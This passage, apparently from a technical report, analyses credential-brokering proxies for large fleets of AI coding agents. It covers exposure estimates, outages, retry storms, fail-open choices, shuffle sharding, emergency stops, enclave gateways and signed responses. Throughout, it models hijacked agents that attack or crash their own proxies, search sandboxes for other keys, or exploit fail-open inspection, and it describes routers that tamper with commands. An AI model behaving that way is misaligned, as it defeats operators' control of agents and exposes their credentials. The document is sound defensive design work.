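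A central proxy also applies configuration mistakes to every agent. By default, an Infisical standalone proxy forwards requests to any website for which it has no credential, because agents often need to read public pages. If an operator wanted a strict allowlist but overlooked this setting, all 1,000 agents could reach those websites. With a proxy on each of 20 hosts, the settings could drift apart, but a wrong setting on one host would affect only 50 agents.

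A central log can help auditors spot a pattern that looks harmless in any one agent's records, such as hundreds of agents writing to the same unusual address. If the logs are separate, someone has to gather them first. Hermes keeps a log on each host, and Infisical's local proxy doesn't log individual requests unless the developer enables it. But an intruder who takes over a central proxy could falsify every agent's future records.

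Operators can have central rules and logs without sending all traffic through one proxy. Infisical's Agent Vault proxies can run in different places while taking their access rules from Infisical and storing logs of agents' requests in a storage bucket the customer owns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sidecar that applies each agent's own rules, then forwards the call to a central gateway that handles budgets and tracing. If the sidecars' calls went to the providers separately, the gateway would need usage counts and agent identities but not necessarily the provider keys. But if every full request still passed through the gateway in plaintext, an attacker who compromised it could read them all.

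### Cost and delay

Running more proxy copies uses more memory and processing. If an idle proxy needed 50 MB, 1,000 copies would take 50 GB and 20 would take 1 GB, although the real figure depends on the software. *Meshlib* (2026), which compares service-mesh designs, credits sidecars with strong isolation but notes that each one adds copying and interprets the same request again. It describes Canal, a centralised mesh, as having lower overhead per service but more network hops and weaker isolation.

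The delay a central proxy adds depends mainly on its distance from the agents. Infisical's *Credential Brokering 101* recommends putting the proxy on the same private subnet as the agents, because an agent makes many calls in a loop and a long round trip on each would be noticeable. Cloudflare's local proxy avoids the trip to a central one. A short hop within one data centre should add little to the time spent waiting for a model, so cost is a better basis than delay for choosing between a nearby central proxy and local ones.

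### Does the blast radius collapse?

Infisical's article also compares brokering with having thousands of agents each hold their own secret, and says that with brokering the "blast radius collapses from 'every agent' to 'the broker.'"

The claim is accurate about the number of places where someone can steal a key, which falls from 1,000 to one. It would be entirely accurate if all the agents had used the same keys. But in Infisical's own comparison the agents have separate keys, so the blast radius grows from three credentials to 3,000. Brokering makes a compromise less likely, which is a different benefit from a small blast radius and can matter more.

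The fewer agents share a proxy, the less secure it has to be for brokering to reduce the expected loss. A central proxy has to be about a thousand times harder to take over than a sandbox's environment is to read. If one agent in ten would leak the credentials in its sandbox, each agent's chance of taking over its proxy has to be below about one in 9,500 with a central proxy, one in 475 with per-host proxies and one in ten with per-agent proxies.

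There is still a good case for centralisation, because a company can concentrate its best engineers, monitoring and testing on one small service, on a machine that never runs an agent's code. If that reduced the central proxy's chance of an outside compromise from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, its expected loss would be 6 credentials, compared with 30 for 1,000 less carefully maintained copies. The company would also have to find and investigate about ten compromised copies, and a small team might miss some. When one stolen credential is enough to cause most of the harm, preventing any compromise matters more than limiting how many credentials each one exposes.

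This case is strongest when the agents belong to one organisation, use many of the same keys and are less of a threat than outside attackers. It is weakest when a platform runs hostile or easily hijacked agents for many customers. Such a platform would do better with small groups arranged by customer rather than by host, because one host may run agents for several customers.

The final table applies these comparisons to the 1,000-agent company, assuming that proxies can obtain only their own agents' credentials except where noted.

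| | One central proxy | One per host (20) | One per agent (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Infisical standalone; *aiAuthZ* | Hermes with iron-proxy; Istio's ztunnel | Infisical local; ZenML; *Caging the Agents* |
| Exposed by taking over one proxy | 3,000 credentials | 150 | 3 |
| Exposed by taking over one sandbox host | None, if the proxy has its own machine | 150 | 150, if the proxies run on that host |
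| Exposed by a poisoned release in every copy | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Exposed by one proxy if each can read the whole secret store | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected loss to outside attackers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss to agents attacking their proxies | 1,897 | 146 | 3 |
| Patching | One update, which affects every agent | 20 updates, which the operator can stage | Up to 1,000, or a new version with each run |
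| Changing a key | About a minute with Infisical | A restart on each host with Hermes | The next run in ZenML's demonstration |
| Rules | Consistent, including any mistakes | Can drift between hosts | Need central management to stay consistent |
| Audit | One log, which one intruder could falsify | 20 logs to gather | May keep no log unless the operator sets one up |
| Running cost | Fewest copies, but an extra network hop | Moderate | Most copies |

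## How outages and overload spread

A proxy outage can stop every agent that depends on the proxy, though it exposes no secrets. Availability needs to be considered separately from credential theft because some setups that keep agents running through a failure also increase the number of credentials an attacker could steal.

### One fault, many stopped agents

If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example share a central proxy and it crashes, all of them lose the network, because the firewall that forces them through the proxy leaves no other route. With a proxy on each of 20 hosts, one crash cuts off 50 agents. A spare copy of the proxy helps if hardware failed, but much less if an agent's request caused the crash, since the agent's client will probably send the same request to the spare.

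A bad configuration sent to every proxy can stop agents in any layout. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026 a configuration update was incompatible with a service that handled authentication for ChatGPT, the API and Codex, and some users saw errors for about 51 minutes. Engineers reversed the change, but a bug in the deployment system let automation apply it again, which caused another 34 minutes of errors.

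One client's excess traffic, even if it isn't hostile, can use up connections or memory that other clients need. Agents' own traffic had knocked out OpenAI's package proxy earlier that July. OpenAI (2026) traced another incident, which lasted more than two hours on 2 June, to an internal service that kept opening connections to a shared backend after a configuration change. API responses slowed and some ChatGPT users couldn't log in.

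When a decrypting proxy's authority certificate expires, every sandbox that trusts it starts rejecting the proxy's connections at the same time. Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but they also give the operator less time to repair a broken renewal system. If certificates last seven days, an unnoticed renewal failure causes an outage within a week.

Rate limits can cause an outage even when the proxy is working. A provider that allows a key 10,000 requests a minute doesn't know that 1,000 agents share it. If one agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 9,000, the other 999 are left with about one request a minute each. Giving each agent its own key helps only if the provider counts requests by key rather than by account.

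Customers often can't tell which fault they are dealing with. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) records that users could not start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, and OpenAI's updates gave no cause.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed post-mortem of a failure that spread through shared proxies. An agent platform that distributes rules to its proxies could fail in the same way, although the proxies in this failure, like those in the 2017 leak, were not agent proxies.

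Every few minutes, a database query produced a file of the traits that Cloudflare's bot detector used to classify visitors, and Cloudflare sent the file to all its machines. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of more tables. The query didn't filter by database, so it started returning duplicate rows. The proxy had reserved memory for 200 traits, well above the 60 or so in use, but the duplicates pushed the file past that limit. The newer version of the proxy crashed instead of rejecting the file.

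The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked human visitors. Both versions relied on the same file, so running two versions changed how the service failed but did not contain the failure.

The change reached the database servers gradually, so for a while the query produced good files on some runs and bad ones on others. The network recovered and failed again, and Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. An attack seemed more likely when their status page, which ran on another company's systems, coincidentally went down too.

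The failure spread to services that used the core proxy, including Workers KV, a key-value store, and Access, which controls logins to customers' applications. Customers without an open session couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page needed Turnstile, a bot check that was also down. An agent platform has similar hidden dependencies. If its proxies look up keys in a store behind another proxy, and that proxy fails, agents stop even though their own proxies are healthy.

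At about 13:05, engineers routed Workers KV and Access around the current core proxy, and errors fell. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had installed an old one by 14:30. Core traffic was largely normal by then, a little over three hours after the first failures, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare's (2025) resilience plan, published a month later, lists the main failure as lasting about two hours and ten minutes and does not explain the difference.

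In the post-mortem, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, add more switches to turn off features, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors. It also promised to stop error reporting from overwhelming its machines, because debugging tools had used much of their processing power during the outage.

### How retries lengthen an outage

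Most client software repeats a request that fails. This works well for a brief, isolated error but can keep an overloaded service from recovering.

Suppose the 1,000 agents normally send 200 requests a second to a proxy that can handle 300. If the proxy fails and each client retries every failed request three times, demand can reach 800 a second. When the proxy restarts, it can't keep up. Requests time out, clients send them again, and the overload may continue long after the original fault is gone.

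AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* warns against retrying at several layers of a system, because the attempts multiply. If three layers each make up to four attempts, one request can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. An agent can add a retry layer that ordinary programs don't have, since the model may respond to an error message by running the command again.

The best-documented outages of a model gateway in 2026 followed this pattern. OpenRouter checks each caller's API key against a cache, so only a small share of requests reach its database (OpenRouter, 2026). At 5:27 UTC on 17 February, the cache dropped its connections to the database and about 20 per cent of requests failed. The cache began to recover 13 minutes later, but it had lost its stored entries, so every request needed a database lookup. This overloaded the database, and 80 to 90 per cent of requests failed for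 the next 25 minutes.

OpenRouter first blamed a simultaneous denial-of-service attack and focused on defending against it. Two days later the cache failed again without an attack, and the service was down or degraded for another 35 minutes. OpenRouter then added circuit breakers, which detect a failing component and limit the requests that reach it, and began refilling the cache at a controlled rate.

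On 12 June 2025, Google turned off the code that was crashing its policy checker within 40 minutes, according to its incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). But in the larger regions, the restarting copies all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The policy checker lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each client wait longer after every failure (perhaps one second, then two, then four) and randomly varies the waits so that the clients don't all retry together.

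A proxy can apply backoff for all its agents, but it has to be careful about which requests it repeats. If the connection breaks after GitHub has created a pull request but before it replies, repeating the request could create a duplicate or return an error that confuses the agent.

A misleading error message also prolongs an outage. When OpenRouter's database was overloaded, callers received a 401 error, "User not found", as a result, and some customers spent time checking valid keys. An agent might even search its sandbox for another key. OpenRouter now returns a 503, which correctly identifies the service as unavailable. During OpenAI's incident of 2 June, a rate-limiting component failed, and Codex requests received error 429, the code for too many requests, as a result. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that a client that responded only by waiting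 would have stayed on the broken path.

A gateway can switch to another model when one fails, but this helps only if the other model is still working. Tech Trenches describes an incident on 25 October 2026 that affected five Anthropic models at once, so a gateway that switched from a larger model to a smaller one on the same API could have received another error. Switching to another company's model is safer, but that model may be down too. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September. The gateway must also hold keys for every company it might switch to, which makes it more valuable to a thief.

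### Failing closed and failing open

A proxy fails closed if traffic stops when the proxy or one of its checks breaks. It fails open if traffic continues without the check. Cloudflare Access failed closed in November 2025. Users who couldn't log in couldn't reach the application, but unauthorized users were kept out too. Existing sessions continued to work.

A proxy that injects credentials mostly fails closed, even if the network lets sandboxes connect directly to the internet when the proxy crashes. An agent's request to GitHub's API would then arrive with a placeholder instead of a token, and GitHub would reject it. Requests that need no key, such as downloads of public packages, would still succeed. The bypass would therefore restore little of the agents' work while giving any hijacked agent unrestricted internet access.

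A proxy can still fail open internally if the part that inspects request bodies crashes and the proxy adds the credential anyway. The agent can then do everything the credential permits with fewer checks, so a hostile agent could crash the inspector on purpose.

Besides failing open or closed, a service that can't read a new configuration can keep using the last one that worked ("fail stale"). Cloudflare (2026) made this the rule after its outages. If a service has no working configuration, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers decided when they reviewed it. Cloudflare's bot detector now fails open, because most customers would rather admit some bots than lose their website. Google also decided to make its policy checker fail open after its outage.

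For an agent proxy, it makes sense to decide this check by check:

| What fails | Sensible response | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of the caller | Closed | The affected agents stop |
| Lookup of a credential | Stale for a short time, then closed | A withdrawn key may stay in use briefly |
| Loading a new list of permitted hosts | Stale | A host that the operator has just removed stays reachable |
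| The shared count of each agent's requests | Open, with a fixed limit in each proxy | Some agents may exceed their share |
| Billing records | Open | Some usage goes unbilled |

Docker's default of caching secrets for 55 minutes could keep agents working through most of the outages described here, but an operator who withdraws a key because an agent is misbehaving would not want to wait that long for the change to take effect.

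### Cells and shuffle sharding

Operators can divide the proxies into cells so that one fault stops fewer agents. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell is an independent copy of the service for a fixed group of clients, and a simple routing layer sends each client to its assigned cell. A surge of requests in one cell doesn't slow the others.

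Cells don't help if one change reaches all of them at once. Google's policy checker ran separately in each region with its own database, but Google copied policy data to every region within seconds. A policy with blank fields crashed the checker around the world.

Shuffle sharding gives each client its own combination of servers instead of a fixed group. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* says the company developed it for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, so that an attack on one customer's domain wouldn't disrupt the others. Route 53 assigns each domain to four of 2,048 virtual name servers. About 730 billion combinations are possible, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

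AWS illustrates the idea with eight servers, assigning two to each client. If eight proxies are split into four fixed pairs, each pair serves 250 of the 1,000 agents. If one agent disables both its proxies, perhaps with a request that crashes them, all 250 agents on that pair lose service.

With shuffle sharding, the eight proxies form 28 different pairs:

$$\binom{8}{2} = \frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28$$

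If the operator spreads the agents evenly over these pairs, about 36 agents share the attacker's pair and lose service. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 include one of the two failed proxies. Agents with those pairs can continue through their other proxy if their clients are set up to try it. The remaining 15 pairs include neither failed proxy.

An attacker who takes over the two proxies instead of disabling them harms more agents. An agent with one healthy proxy and one hostile proxy still has service, but the hostile proxy can obtain the agent's credentials. This exposes agents assigned to the attacker's pair or to any of the 12 pairs that share one proxy with it, for a total of 13 of the 28 pairs.

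| What one agent does to both its proxies | Four fixed pairs | 28 shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Disables them: agents without service | 25% (250) | 3.6% (about 36) |
| Takes them over: agents exposed | 25% (250) | 46% (about 464) |
| Takes them over: credentials exposed | 750 | About 1,393 |

Spreading agents over more combinations for availability can therefore expose their secrets more widely. AWS's explanation covers only availability, which makes sense for Route 53 because its name servers give out mostly public answers, but a proxy's credentials are private.

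For $n$ proxies with $k$ assigned to each agent, the shares of agents affected under shuffle sharding are

$$\text{without service} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{exposed} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With fixed groups of $k$ proxies out of $n$, an agent that disables its proxies stops $k/n$ of agents, and one that takes them over exposes the same share. With shuffled assignment, 100 proxies and two per agent give 4,950 possible pairs, so each of the 1,000 agents could have its own pair and disable both proxies without stopping any other agent. Taking over both would still expose about 4 per cent of agents, compared with 2 per cent for fixed pairs. Adding proxies reduces exposure in both designs, but it remains nearly twice as high with shuffled assignment.

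These figures assume that each proxy can obtain the credentials of every agent assigned to it and that the attacker takes over both proxies. An attacker who takes over only one of the eight proxies exposes 250 agents in either design.

Shuffle sharding also needs more spare capacity than fixed pairs. After two proxies fail, the other six carry the traffic of 27 of the 28 groups, so each handles about 29 per cent more than before. Without that capacity, the agents that switch proxies could overload the healthy ones and spread the outage. With fixed pairs, losing one pair doesn't change the traffic on the other three.

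An operator could reasonably use shuffled groups for proxies that only forward public downloads. It could use fixed groups for proxies that hold keys, and assign all of a customer's agents to the same group.

### Staged changes and per-agent limits

Releasing a change to a few agents first would limit many of these failures. Before November 2025, Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. It also runs separate copies of its Workers system for different groups of customers and updates the copy for free customers first.

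A staged release can catch a bug only if the faulty code runs during the stages. Google released the faulty version of its policy checker region by region and saw no problem, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. A policy of that kind arrived two weeks later and reached every region almost at once. A staged release of an agent proxy could miss the same kind of bug unless it includes agents that use the unusual features, such as AWS request signing.

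Changes meant to prevent outages can also cause them. In February 2026, a Cloudflare outage began with a change that automated a risky manual procedure as part of a programme to prevent outages (Cloudflare, 2026).

Limits on each agent's requests, open connections and data reduce the harm from an agent stuck in a loop. If the proxy from the retry example can handle 300 requests a second, a limit of three a second leaves room for short bursts and prevents any one agent from using more than 1 per cent of the proxy's capacity. But 1,000 agents that all reach the limit would send 3,000 requests a second, so the proxy also needs a total limit and a rule for which requests to refuse first. Neither limit stops a single malformed request from crashing the proxy, so the operator also needs separate processes or cells.

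### Stopping every agent at once

Because every agent depends on it, a central proxy can cause a general outage, but it is also a good place for an emergency stop. If 1,000 agents share a proxy, one rule can block them all and withhold their credentials, without anyone having to find each sandbox. If each agent has its own proxy, the stop command must reach all 1,000 proxies, and any agent whose proxy does not receive it keeps running.

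The stop command must close open connections as well as refuse new ones. It can't undo changes an agent has already made elsewhere or stop programs the agent has started on outside servers. Code inside the sandbox also keeps running until the operator shuts the sandbox down. If an agent has taken over the proxy, the command may not work, so the operator needs another way to cut the connection, such as a firewall on a separate machine.

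Staff also need access to the controls during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, and in both of its outages in late 2025 those protections kept some engineers from the tools they needed. It has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. Google's first public report of its 2025 outage came about an hour late because its status system was also down.

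Even a kill switch that has worked before can fail in an untested case. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) used one to turn off an internal testing tool. The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule, and it triggered an old bug in one version of the proxy. The change reached every server within seconds, so requests for sites carrying about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for roughly 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly favours kill switches, because complex systems will always behave unexpectedly and engineers need ways to change them while they run.

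A similar bug that stopped all agents would do little harm in a command meant to stop them all, but it would matter more in a command to stop one agent, because operators who expect a narrow stop to disrupt everyone will hesitate to use it. OpenAI's responders let a suspicious run continue in June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If responders had a tested way to stop a single run, a wrong decision would do less harm, and they could keep the general stop for cases in which nobody knows which agents are involved.

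Google's switch was ready about 25 minutes into its incident and took roughly another 15 to reach every region, which would be a long time if agents were attacking another company. A fast channel that can only block traffic would let operators act sooner without letting every faulty configuration spread just as quickly.

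## Reducing what a shared proxy can read or use

An emergency stop limits how long an attacker can use a proxy, but it can't take back what they have already copied. To limit what an attacker can steal, an operator has to keep plaintext and usable credentials out of the proxy.

### Leaving traffic encrypted

A shared proxy can read and use the least in passthrough mode, where it checks only the hostname and forwards the connection without decrypting it. An attacker who took over the proxy would find a record of each agent's connections, but no plaintext or credentials for those sites. They could cut connections and use the proxy's own network access, but they couldn't impersonate a site, because the agent's client checks the site's real certificate.

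*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a sandbox for one developer's machine that works this way. Its network proxy accepts only encrypted connections to a short list of hosts, including GitHub, the Python package index and several model APIs. Kernel rules on the host machine block other routes out. The proxy never decrypts traffic, so the sandbox doesn't have to trust an extra certificate authority for the proxy. NVIDIA's OpenShell decrypts traffic so that it can apply rules to request methods and paths.

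Winninger's sandbox also needs fewer injected keys. The agent clones the code from a read-only copy on the host, and the developer later fetches the agent's commits and decides which to merge, so the agent needs no token to push to GitHub. But a separate proxy reads every prompt and response in the agent's model calls to check for prompt injection, so anyone who took over that proxy could follow the agent's work.

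Passthrough gives the operator less control. According to Permit's *Security*, the proxy doesn't apply path or method rules, inject credentials or search responses for secrets on a passthrough connection. Revoking an agent's access also takes effect more slowly, because an open passthrough connection keeps working until the client closes it or it has been idle too long, whereas in decrypting mode the proxy checks for revocation at each new request. Permit's default limit of 600 requests a minute for each agent and host probably has little effect in passthrough, because the proxy can't count requests inside an encrypted connection.

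A passthrough proxy also can't check whose account a request uses, so it couldn't apply a fix like the one Anthropic made for Claude Cowork. On some hosting networks, a client can name a permitted site in the handshake and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection (domain fronting). Many large networks now refuse such requests, but a passthrough proxy can't check whether the two sites match.

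By default, Permit passes traffic through without decrypting it, but the operator can turn on decryption for particular domains. The company with 1,000 agents could decrypt only the traffic to its model provider, code host and package registry, which need injected keys, and pass everything else through. That would protect traffic such as logins to internal websites, but a takeover of the proxy would still expose all 3,000 credentials. It would also expose prompts and source code, because most of the sensitive traffic goes to the services that need keys. If the package registry were public and needed no key, the company could pass that traffic through too, leaving 2,000 credentials in the proxy. The operator also has to protect the stored credentials, because Permit's gateway saves them in plaintext unless the operator turns on encryption.

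### Credentials that expire sooner or permit less

Where the proxy has to add a credential, the operator can make it less useful to a thief by shortening its lifetime. If an intruder copies a one-year token from the proxy and leaves, they can use it for six months on average, assuming the theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life. A ten-minute token would give them five minutes on average.

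| What happens | One-year token: average time the intruder can use it | Ten-minute tokens: average time the intruder can use them |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder copies the token and leaves, and nobody notices | Six months | Five minutes |
| The intruder copies the token and leaves, and the owner revokes it a day later | One day | Five minutes |
| The intruder stays in the proxy for nine days, until the operator shuts them out and revokes everything | Nine days | Nine days |

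OpenAI took nine days to find the unauthorised account in its package proxy. Short token lifetimes don't help against an intruder who stays that long. They also fail if the intruder can copy the login the proxy uses to request tokens, because the intruder could then request more from elsewhere. The service that issues tokens should therefore accept requests only from the proxy's own machine, and only for agents that are running.

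If tokens lasted ten minutes, the issuing service would have to produce five a second for 1,000 agents with three tokens each. If the service failed, every agent would lose access within ten minutes. One-hour tokens would give the operator more time for repairs, but a thief could use a stolen token for 30 minutes on average.

An owner can also restrict what a token permits. GitHub lets the owner limit a token to chosen repositories and to certain permissions within them, so a thief who copied one agent's token might reach one repository instead of everything the developer can open. Permissions seldom match a task exactly, though. An agent normally must push a branch before opening a pull request, and the permission that allows this also lets it push to any other branch without a protection rule.

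Narrow tokens protect the company less well when an attacker takes over a central proxy. The attacker gets all 1,000 tokens, which together give access to every repository an agent is working on. The operator also has to choose the permissions for each task and correct the ones that turn out too narrow, and this extra work tempts people to issue broad tokens.

### Credentials that need a second secret

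A bound token, unlike a bearer token, works only if the caller can also prove that it holds a particular private key. For each request under DPoP, an internet standard published in 2023, the client uses that key to sign a short statement that includes the method, address and time. The service checks the signature against the key tied to the token.

Binding a token to a key achieves little if the proxy holds both in memory, because an intruder can copy both. If the sandbox keeps the key and the proxy adds the token, an intruder needs to break into both to use the service from elsewhere. An intruder inside the proxy could still change a request's body as it passes through, because DPoP's signed statement doesn't cover the body.

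Another kind of binding uses a client certificate in the TLS connection. It is a poor fit for a decrypting proxy, because the proxy opens its own connection to the service and so must be able to use the private key. Both kinds work only if the destination supports them, and most services that coding agents use still issue ordinary bearer tokens.

A signing service keeps a private key on a separate machine, or in a hardware module, and returns only signatures. For a request to AWS, the proxy could send the service the method, path, headers and a hash of the body, then attach the signature it returned. The service could refuse to sign requests for paths the agent has no reason to use, without reading the body. An intruder in the proxy could obtain signatures for as long as they had access, but they couldn't copy the key.

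AWS derives each signing key for one day, one region and one service, so the signing service could instead give the proxy that derived key. A thief could sign requests dated that day for that service and region, but couldn't work out the underlying secret. The proxy would avoid an extra network trip each time, although the signing service could no longer check each request's path.

A signing service can protect the proxy's certificate authority in the same way. If the service issues certificates only for permitted hostnames, someone who copies the proxy's memory gets the keys for a few websites instead of the ability to impersonate any website.

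The signing service is also shared, so its failure can stop many agents. It helps only with destinations that accept signatures, whereas requests to GitHub's API and most model APIs must include the token itself.

### Hiding traffic from the host with an enclave

The measures that protect credentials still leave prompts and responses readable in the proxy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a design that hides prompts and responses from the operator of a model gateway. AEGIS moves the code that handles plaintext into an enclave and keeps the code for logins, provider account selection and billing outside it.

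A client first has to know what code the enclave should run. The operator publishes the source code with a measurement, which is a hash of the image the enclave will load, and records the release in a public log. The client, or a coding agent working for it, reviews the source, rebuilds the image and checks that its hash matches the published measurement.

At the start of each session, a small program running beside the agent sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware platform that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the certificate hash ties it to this connection. If any check fails, the program sends nothing further. The closest earlier gateways let the client check only after it has sent its prompt, which is too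 late to keep the prompt from an impostor.

The agent's request then passes through the host encrypted, and the enclave decrypts it. The enclave queries the host for the account to use, and the host returns a provider, a policy name and the provider's key. The host can't supply an address. The enclave looks up the policy in a fixed list inside the measured image, which has three valid entries in the prototype. It adds the key, forwards the request body unchanged and returns the response as it arrives. The host gets token counts, status and timing for billing.

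The relay that does this has 851 lines of code, or 1,236 by a broader count, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source gateway that runs in an enclave. To test whether coding agents could review a program this small, the researchers planted ten faults in it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. However, the researchers chose the faults themselves, and the 851 lines exclude shared base software that is also in the enclave.

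### What AEGIS stopped and what it cost

The researchers replayed the kinds of attack described in Liu and colleagues' study of routers, including altered commands, swapped package names and searches for secrets. All of them succeeded against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS. When the researchers captured a live response on the host, they found only encrypted data. The result is convincing for these attacks because they all need plaintext that the host no longer has. The proofs assume that the relay forwards data faithfully, which the researchers tested but did not formally verify.

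For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay running as an ordinary program on the host added 3.7, so the enclave and the checks around it account for 2 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds at 1 MB and 183 at 4 MB. Coding agents often resend a long history with each call. A history of 200,000 tokens of English text is about 0.8 MB, which might add around 50 milliseconds per call. That is small compared with the median of about one second for a complete request to a real provider.

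The enclave had two virtual processors and handled 16 simultaneous requests without much extra delay. A company with 1,000 agents could easily send more than 16 at once, and the tests don't show how well many enclaves would work together.

AEGIS also loses some of the benefits of a proxy. The relay applies no content rules and keeps no record of prompts, so the operator can't use it to stop an agent from sending customer data to a permitted model. It serves only a few model APIs. To use it for general egress, the operator would need a much longer list of destinations, and each change to the list would require a new image for clients to check again.

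### What an attacker on the host would still get

An attacker who took over the host would still get the provider keys, because the host supplies them to the enclave. At the company with 1,000 agents, the attacker would get every model key the gateway holds but couldn't read the agents' prompts in transit. The attacker could also choose which provider account handled a request. If the provider let account owners look up past requests, a dishonest operator could use the account to read what the enclave had hidden.

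The host also sees the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a response. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites earlier work that reconstructed text from this information and explains that a gateway operator is especially well placed to do the same because it sees every connection and can collect examples from its own accounts. The enclave could add padding that the operator couldn't turn off, but the prototype doesn't do this.

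AEGIS assumes that one operator owns all the provider accounts. Several clients can share the gateway, but the design doesn't let clients who distrust the operator keep their own provider keys in it. The researchers suggest encrypting each key so that only the enclave can read it, but they haven't built this. They also exclude from their threat model physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as how long the processor takes. Such attacks have broken other enclaves.

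Attestation also identifies only the code that the enclave loaded, so it would still look correct if a hostile agent later exploited a flaw in that code and could read other agents' requests. A small relay has fewer places for such a flaw, and separate enclaves for separate customers would limit the damage.

### Keeping the provider keys from the host

The design in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) restricts access to credentials more than AEGIS does. The owner of a provider account checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts the account's key so that only that enclave can decrypt it. The gateway's operator forwards the encrypted key but never holds a readable copy. The enclave keeps the key only in memory, so the owner has to send it again after every restart.

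Their enclave also enforces a contract that the client sends with its request. A contract might put provider A first, allow provider B only after a timeout at A, and set what each may charge. The enclave permits only what both the contract and the operator's policy allow. When the response ends, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the usage, the price and a hash of the response. The client can then detect a gateway that went straight to a cheaper provider or hid a failed attempt. AEGIS, by contrast, lets the host choose among the permitted providers.

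This takes more trusted code, because the enclave has to interpret contracts, adapt requests to each provider and calculate charges. The signed record can also reveal something about the prompt, because it contains a hash of the request. Someone who guesses the text can hash the guess and check for a match.

When handling one request at a time, Wang and Tian's system added 0.44 milliseconds to an ordinary gateway's latency at the 95th percentile. Its highest throughput was 79 per cent of the ordinary gateway's. Those figures come from a single Apple computer without an enclave, so they don't show that the system is faster than AEGIS. The enclave prototype completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted provider. Wang and Tian tested fallback between providers separately, using simulated responses.

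In this design, an attacker who controlled the host could stop the service, watch the size and timing of traffic, and read the signed records, but would not get the provider keys. This makes the design better suited to a gateway that serves several customers with their own accounts.

### Why some code has to read the request

Both designs still decrypt every request somewhere, because providers accept only ordinary HTTPS requests and any program that adds the key can read the rest of the request. If the agent's own software opened the encrypted connection to the provider, the gateway would see no plaintext, but the agent would need the key. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* concludes that a gateway's designers can choose what kind of code to trust with the plaintext, but they have to trust some.

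Providers could let a shared proxy handle requests without reading the prompts by accepting each request in two parts. The proxy would read the model's name and add the credential in one part, while the prompt stayed encrypted in the other until it reached the provider. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include an optional layer of this kind in a system called sign-c, described in *Rewriting the Response Path*. A company's proxy could then add keys and count usage, but it could no longer inspect prompts. A gateway running in an enclave could also forward encrypted requests to a second enclave that it had checked, and only the second enclave would need to read them.

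### What signed responses would change

If providers signed their responses, clients could detect a router's changes, but the router could still read everything it forwards. In March 2026, Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* reported that OpenAI did not sign its API responses and that Anthropic signed the model's extended thinking but not its text or tool calls.

So that honest gateways can reformat responses without invalidating the signature, a sign-c component on the provider's side signs only the parts of each response that determine what the agent does: the name and arguments of each tool call and the reason the response ended. Before signing, it converts these parts to a standard form that survives reformatting. The signature also covers the request and the turn in the conversation. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts.

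A dishonest proxy could remove a provider's signature from a response, so the program receiving the response must already have a list of which providers sign and reject any unsigned response from them. It also needs each provider's public key from a source the proxy can't alter, such as the program's own signed installer.

Luo and colleagues report that sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167 per cent to the response time. They ran the signing component on a gateway in front of the models, since the providers don't offer it. The result therefore shows that the method adds little delay, but not how well it would work with every format that commercial gateways produce. By default, sign-c also leaves ordinary text unsigned, so an agent that runs code from the text of a reply would need an extended version.

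The program beside the agent also signs outgoing requests. If a provider rejected unsigned requests for an account, a key stolen from the proxy would be useless on its own, much like a stolen bound token.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes signing the complete response. To allow for honest changes, each trusted intermediary that rewrites a request or response adds a signed receipt, and the client checks the chain of receipts. For a streamed response, each piece feeds into a running hash, so the client can detect removed, added or reordered pieces. Guan notes that the signature confirms that a trusted party linked this response to this request, but not that the answer is true, that a particular model produced it, or that the provider added no hidden instructions.

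Operators who run their own models can sign responses without waiting for a commercial provider to do so. *llm-sign*, an add-on for the model server vLLM, signs chat responses with the key of the server's TLS certificate. It doesn't cover streamed responses, which limits its use for agents that stream their answers.

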